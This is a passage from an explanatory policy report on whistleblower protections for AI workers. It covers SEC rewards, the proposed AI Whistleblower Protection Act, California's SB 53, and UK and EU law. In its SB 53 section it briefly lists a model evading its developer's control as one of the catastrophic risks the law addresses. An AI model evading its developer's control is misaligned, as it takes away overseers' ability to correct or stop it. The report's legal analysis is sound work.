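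Companies also worry that employees will skip internal channels and go straight to the government for the money. Inman says her clients told a superior first and expected thanks. Beri and Baker found that half of the whistleblowers they studied started inside the organization, and at least 83 percent had gone outside by the end. The SEC does not require an internal report, but making one can raise the award. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her report as if it had arrived on the day she reported internally. But the retaliation rule encourages her to go to the SEC first, because at a private company the Dodd-Frank Act does not protect her until she has written to the SEC. Congress could fix that by protecting internal reports too, and companies that want to hear bad news first have a good reason to support the change.

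Inman also has a financial interest in rewards, because whistleblower firms like hers usually take a share of the award instead of charging hourly fees. A firm that took a third of a $10 million award would earn about $3.3 million. Her comments about frightened employees trusting lawyers who never defend corporations address loyalty more than fees. The usual defense of such fees is that they let a dismissed engineer with no savings hire a good lawyer, and that they give the lawyer no reason to take a hopeless case.

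It is a fair defense, but the same incentive discourages lawyers from taking the second and third cases, where there is no award to share. It might also tempt a lawyer to recommend the SEC when a safety official would be more helpful. In Inman's favor, Psst charges nothing for its legal help, and her firm has backed state AI laws that would bring it no obvious income. A worker can protect herself by asking any lawyer what they would advise if no reward were available.

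### Reporting to a less active SEC

A reward program can pay out only what its agency collects, and the SEC is bringing fewer cases. The SEC (2026) counted 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Actions Drop to Estimated 308 in Fiscal 2026* (2026) gives a total of 456 for the year before. The SEC won $1.095 billion in sanctions in 2026. Even if whistleblowers had prompted every case and every company had paid in full, rewards of 30 percent would have totaled about $330 million. The agency also lost 17 percent of its staff during fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026).

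SEC whistleblower awards fell from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026). The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. But *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that awards partly recovered by the end of that year, to more than $158 million for 65 people. The average was about $2.4 million per person, roughly double the 2025 figure but far below the $8.8 million of 2023.

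The average award is larger than what a typical recipient gets. When Wang looked in August, three people had received almost 90 percent of the year's money, and 14 had received less than $500,000 each. Stephen Kohn, the lawyer for the OpenAI whistleblowers who went to the SEC in 2024, complained that small awards and denials on technical grounds fail to attract senior executives. Half a million dollars would look small to many AI researchers, whose shares may be worth several times that.

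The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, says case counts and dollar amounts are not the most telling measures of enforcement. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) warns companies not to relax, since the agency's leaders want staff to open more cases that match their priorities. Those priorities include fraud and misleading disclosures, so a plain lie to investors about an AI product should still interest the SEC. A smaller staff seems less likely to pursue a subtle half-truth about safety testing.

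Other US reward programs offer AI whistleblowers limited help. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, recently awarded more than $11 million to 14 people, according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026). However, few AI workers will have evidence about derivatives. The False Claims Act applies only when public money is involved, but it depends less on officials' priorities because a whistleblower can continue alone if the government declines her case.

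A less active SEC reduces a whistleblower's chance of a reward more than her protection against retaliation. An employee who has written to the SEC can sue over retaliation herself, whether or not the agency opens a case. Later SEC leadership may also act on her tip, because the agency generally has five years to seek penalties for fraud and can have ten to recover the profits. She gains little by waiting to report until enforcement picks up, since the SEC can cut her award for the delay and somebody else may report first.

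## When no existing law is broken: new protections in the US, UK and EU

The SEC can do little for a researcher whose company builds a dangerous model without breaking a law or misleading investors. Legislators in the US Congress, California and the EU have started to write protections for such researchers, and an older British law already covers some of them.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

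Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. One of them, the Democrat Chris Coons, said he had long worried that technology companies know much more about the risks of their products than regulators do, according to his office's *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsored the House version.

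Under the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, current and former employees and independent contractors could report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI, such as poor protection of a server holding a leading model, even if nobody has exploited it.

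Luskin pointed out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that, under the bill, a worker would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. She would need a reasonable belief that she was reporting a violation or vulnerability. She could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, or a supervisor or colleague with the authority to deal with the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so the bill would probably not have covered any disclosures to METR by the researchers OpenAI fired in October.

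A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided her case within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs.

The bill's rules of proof come from a law for airline workers. The worker has to show that her report contributed to the punishment, and the employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. This is close to the change Inman wants in American retaliation law. But under the airline law, workers also have only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department. The bill's longer time limits, of three years or more, apply to the later lawsuit, so a worker who waited a year might be too late to file that complaint.

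No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first. A company could not use an NDA to justify punishing a worker for reporting to Congress. However, the bill would not have freed Daniel Kokotajlo to criticize OpenAI in public, because it protects only reports made to officials or to people inside the company.

The bill contains no reward. It does not fine companies for retaliating either, so there would be no penalty for a worker to share.

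According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. The concern is reasonable in general but weak against this bill, because few people outside the company could receive a report.

Grassley's bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee, and PolicySoup's tracker page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, shows no later step. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the defense bill gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. By mid-October the House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate had only a committee version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).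 The whistleblower protections had not become law by early December. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Amendments proposed in July 2026

AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, want Congress to strengthen the bill before passing it. The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) sets out their proposed amendments.

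Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". The law for federal employees protects a report of a substantial and specific danger whatever the employer did about it. Under Grassley's bill, the worker's case would also depend on the company's response. Suppose she warns that a model could help someone attack a power grid, and the company holds one meeting and releases the model a week later. Its lawyers could argue that the meeting was an appropriate response. She would need only a reasonable belief that it wasn't, so the problem is smaller than Gitau and colleagues suggest. But the phrase has no settled meaning, and the first whistleblowers would have to litigate it.

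Gitau and colleagues also propose an amendment to protect outside evaluators. If a nonprofit tests a company's models without pay, its researchers are neither the company's employees nor its contractors, so the bill would not stop the company from pressing the nonprofit to take one of them off the work. The amendment would cover anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

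They also want back pay to include equity. The median Anthropic engineer makes about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and roughly half of that is equity. If that engineer were out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $1.1 million with equity and about half that without it. Courts have not settled whether shares an employee has yet to earn should count.

Under another amendment, punishing a worker within 90 days of her report would count as retaliation unless the company proved otherwise. Others would protect workers' visas, let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1 percent of its worldwide revenue, and ban contracts that discourage reporting, as Rule 21F-17 does. The groups do not propose a reward program.

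The boldest amendment would protect workers who go public after official channels have failed, or when they reasonably believe that those channels would be futile or that the danger is imminent and serious. Gitau and colleagues concede that the US has no precedent for this. The "Right to Warn" signers asked companies for a similar protection, which would have let each employee decide whether to go public. Under the amendment, a court could review that decision, but only after the information was public.

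### California's SB 53

California already protects some reports about dangers that break no law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only the largest projects reach. It protects certain employees who report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe it.

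The threshold is high. A model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A warning that a chatbot had given deadly medical advice to a hundred people in separate conversations would not qualify.

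The text of SB 53 fairly clearly limits its protection for warnings of catastrophic risk to "covered employees", though accounts of the law differ on whom it covers. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can warn a supervisor, a covered colleague with authority to investigate, California's attorney general or a federal authority. Other employees in California must rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, an older law that protects reports of legal violations to the government or inside the company. That section protects them if they report that their employer has broken SB 53, but neither law protects them if they report a danger that breaks no law.

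Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported critics' complaint that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards. Earlier versions had included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. A high threshold at least discourages disputes over minor risks, but limiting protection by job is harder to defend, because people often learn of a danger outside their own work. In the earlier example, three employees might have used Psst's safe to compare notes about a test that supposedly lasted two weeks. The test engineer would probably be covered, but the product manager and the press officer would not.

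SB 53 helps those two employees in another way. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, and no frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If their company promises two weeks of testing in its framework but stops after three days, it has broken California law even if it never mentioned the tests to investors. The press officer could then report the violation under section 1102.5, but he would receive no share of any penalty.

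### The dispute over preemption

Congress could cancel much of this through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Inman has publicly opposed preemption. She probably supports Grassley's bill, but the evidence is indirect, and she is not known to have discussed its terms. Psst and 21 other groups signed a letter supporting the bill on June 10, 2025, but Whistleblower Partners did not. Psst and Whistleblower Partners both signed a second letter, dated December 2, that supported the bill and opposed preemption. When Inman publicized that letter the next day, she mentioned only preemption.

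Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed the December letter, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signers argued that preemption would leave insiders with "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". Many states protect employees who report illegal conduct. If Congress cancelled a state's ban on some use of AI, a company could legally adopt that use, and an employee who reported it could lose her protection even though the state's whistleblower statute had not changed. SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risk could disappear as well.

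The signers therefore refused in advance to trade state AI laws for a federal whistleblower act. Their argument is strong if Congress removes state rules without replacing them, but weaker against Grassley's bill, which would protect a report of a substantial and specific danger even if no AI law existed. Among legal violations, the bill covers only those of federal law, so keeping the state laws would not extend its protection to more reports unless Congress adopted the amendment from AIWI and CARMA that adds them. The signers' worry about enforcement is more serious, because a worker who warns an official may be safe from dismissal, but her warning does little good if the official has no power to act.

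Supporters of a national standard note that developers sell the same model in every state. Obernolte wants a "clear federal framework" that promotes innovation and protects Americans from new risks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Complying with fifty sets of rules would be hardest for small companies. Workers could benefit from a single standard too, since SB 53 doesn't protect an engineer in Texas. The letter's signers accept that Congress may set national standards, but they want states to be free to go further.

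In June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan proposed roughly the trade that the signers had rejected. Their draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), includes a whistleblower section that opens in almost the same words as Grassley's bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also preempt state laws for three years. But it would require large developers to hire independent auditors, so whistleblowers could report violations of some new federal rules. The audit requirement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

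President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), though an order cannot repeal a state law. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On December 4, however, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, none of which would preempt stronger state laws.

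### The UK

British law covers a wider range of disclosures. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a worker can reveal information if she reasonably believes that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a likely danger to someone's health or safety. She does not have to identify a broken law. The act also voids contract terms that forbid protected disclosures and does not cap compensation for workers dismissed for making them.

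UK law is less helpful about where to report. An engineer at Google DeepMind in London can tell her employer, but to tell a regulator, she generally has to choose one from a government list and report something within its remit. Britain has no general AI regulator to put on that list. The UK AI Security Institute has expertise in frontier models, but it is a research body without a regulator's powers. She can go to a journalist under stricter conditions, for instance if she has already told her employer or reasonably fears a cover-up, and if going public is reasonable in the circumstances.

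Tribunals have also read "likely" to mean more than possible, so a warning about an improbable disaster that would kill a great many people could go unprotected. Most self-employed contractors have no protection.

Inman's work in Britain has mostly been about paying whistleblowers, and she has long argued for American-style rewards there. But in 2014 Britain's financial regulators advised against such rewards because they saw little evidence that payment produced more or better information.

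HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, took a different view in November 2025. It now offers informants up to 30 percent of the tax it recovers through their tip if it recovers more than £1.5 million. Inman wrote that she was "chuffed" by the decision and by having helped argue for it, and she cited the success of a similar American program. Her post did not mention AI, and the scheme would help an AI worker only if the company had evaded tax.

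### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, such as product safety and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to breaches of that Act. An AI worker in Paris or Berlin therefore relies on the French or German whistleblower law that implements the Directive.

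Member states had to adopt those laws by December 2021. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025, and Article 87 began to apply on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for anonymous tips in November 2025.

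The Directive covers contractors, job applicants, volunteers and suppliers' staff as well as employees. A worker may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if she reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent. If her employer punishes her after a report, the employer must justify the punishment. Inman wants the US to copy this rule. Her known comments on it concern whistleblowers generally, and she has said nothing publicly about Article 87.

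To be protected, a worker still needs reasonable grounds to suspect that what she reports breaches EU law. The AI Act makes this condition easier to meet because it requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. Testing a very dangerous model for only three days might break that rule, but it would break no law in most of the US.

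Other gaps remain. Some national laws list the EU rules they cover and may need updating to include the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a tip, but the Directive will hardly help her if her American employer fires her in California. The Directive also does not require rewards, and EU law entitles her to none. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, so a company with €20 billion in revenue could owe €600 million. At the SEC's rates, the whistleblower would receive between €60 million and €180 million of that fine.

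Many potential whistleblowers also doubt that officials could use what they were told. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, describes a survey in which no respondent was confident that regulators would understand their concerns. About half doubted that they could tell a serious concern from a minor one.

### One engineer in three legal systems

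Suppose an engineer finds that her company's new model can guide an amateur through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. The company has broken no laws and told no lies, and it plans to release the model next month. She tells her manager, then an official, and finally a reporter.

| Law that applies | Telling her manager | Telling an official | Telling a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law today | Usually no protection | Usually no protection | No protection |
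| Grassley's bill, if passed | Protected if the company's response seems inadequate | Protected on the same condition | No protection |
| California's SB 53 | Protected if her job involves managing such risks | Protected on the same condition | No protection |
| UK | Protected if danger is likely | Protected if a listed regulator handles the matter | Protected under strict conditions |
| EU | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach | Protected on the same condition | Protected if she also meets the conditions for going public |

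In California, a virus that could kill more than 50 people in one outbreak would meet the threshold, so whether the law protects her depends on her job. If she worked on the model's billing system and found the problem by accident, she would be better protected in New York, where a general whistleblower law covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, whatever the employee's job.

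In London, she could report her concern to her manager with some confidence that she would be protected, but she might struggle to find the right official to tell. In Berlin, a lawyer would probably advise her to write that the company had breached the AI Act by failing to reduce a systemic risk. Even if the company had complied, she would still be protected as long as her suspicion was reasonable.

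She could not count on a reward in any of these places, because a company that has broken no law owes no penalty that a government could share with her. To pay her, a government would have to find the money elsewhere or first make it illegal to release such a model.
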